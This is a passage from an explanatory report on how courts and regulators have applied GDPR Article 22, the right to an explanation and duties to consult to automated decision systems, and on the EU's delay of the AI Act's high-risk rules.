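Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same test to a public body two weeks later. The country's employment service had planned to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, while its advisers kept the final say. A lower court had ruled that the advisers' final say was enough to avoid Article 22. The higher court sent the case back for the lower court to establish how strongly the advisers' decisions would depend on the estimate. A city that defends its fraud-flagging system by saying an investigator reads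 every claim would probably face similar questions.

Courts have also clarified the right to an explanation. A telephone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to an authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to the information. A court could read Article 86 of the AI Act in the same way, since it also concerns what people can learn about a decision against them.

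Regulators have also enforced Article 22 of the GDPR with fines. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. Among other breaches, the company had not given riders a proper way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit.

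However, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person made the decision, not how well they made it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often overrode the AI, so a court would probably have called their choices human, but those choices still reflected some of the AI's discrimination. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to reduce that kind of harm, and the older rulings on Article 22 provide no method for measuring whether it does.

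White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the GDPR amendments the Commission proposed in the same package are still under negotiation. The Commission's version would reword Article 22 so that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead.

Welfare claimants can also invoke the right to private life, which does not depend on Article 22. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from different agencies and flag possible welfare fraud. Civil society groups and the trade union federation FNV sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was too opaque to verify. The court left open whether a fraud flag was an automated decision. SyRI is similar to the city's system, and claimants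 elsewhere could make the same argument without waiting for the AI Act.

### Penalties for not asking people

No data protection authority appears to have fined an organisation solely for failing to seek people's views under Article 35(9) of the GDPR. The article requires this only "where appropriate", which makes such a case hard to bring, and an authority that finds a bad impact assessment usually has simpler breaches to cite.

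Two cases about schools come close to enforcing a duty to consult the people affected. In Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, Chelmer Valley High School introduced facial recognition for canteen payments in 2023 without first assessing the risks. The British regulator reprimanded the school in 2024 and noted that it had not consulted parents and pupils, but the breach was the missing assessment, and the school paid no fine. In Sweden, a school in Skellefteå tested facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. In 2019 the data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), partly for not consulting the authority. Regulators have therefore enforced the duty to consult the regulator more strongly than the duty to consult those affected.

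Labour law has produced the strongest result. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's pilot of new AI tools because it had started before the works council finished giving its opinion. The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the court treated the pilot as a first stage of introducing the tools. It ordered the suspension to last until the consultation was over, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for each breach. The ruling gave the works council more time and a chance to be heard, but no power to veto the tools.

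Such duties have limits even where works councils are strong. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not monitor them through the tool, and the works council had no right of co-determination on the ground of monitoring.

EU law gives workers little protection if national law doesn't require employers to inform or consult them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to information and consultation at work. But Lewis and colleagues point out that, according to the Court of Justice, this right takes full effect only once EU or national law makes it more specific. An employee therefore can't rely on the Charter alone to make a private employer consult staff about a CV-screening tool.

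The French case shows that courts can enforce a duty to consult about AI. It helped that the law named a body to consult, that this body could sue, and that the judge could halt the project. Article 26(7) of the AI Act only requires employers to inform workers, so it won't lead to such rulings by itself. Rejected applicants and benefit claimants have no works council to sue for them.

### Time to prepare or a weaker law

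The EU's legislators rushed through the delay of the high-risk rules so that it would take effect before the original deadline. The European Parliament and Council cite the late standards and authorities, and say the delay is meant to make compliance easier without reducing protection. The Danish case supports part of this reasoning. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business association Dansk Industri complained to B.T. that companies can't postpone compliance themselves, so they should be able to expect an authority that can advise them.

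AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the consumer organisation BEUC said the Omnibus deal weakened key protections, while the industry associations CCIA and Digitaleurope called it a missed opportunity.

The argument about standards is fairly strong for human oversight. Without a standard, a vendor has to guess what counts as effective oversight and how to test it, and an inspector has little to measure the result against. Vendors of new systems will eventually face the same Article 14 duty. But most systems launched before December 2027 stay exempt, so the applicants they rank lose the protection permanently.

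The same argument is much weaker for the duties to inform. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software will rank them. A lack of supervisory authorities is not a convincing reason for delay either, because the EU let similar duties on chatbots and deepfakes start on time even though Denmark had nobody to supervise them. A better reason is that employers need to know which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on this were still a draft in May 2026. Once the guidelines are final, legislators have little reason to make applicants wait until December 2027 for a notice.
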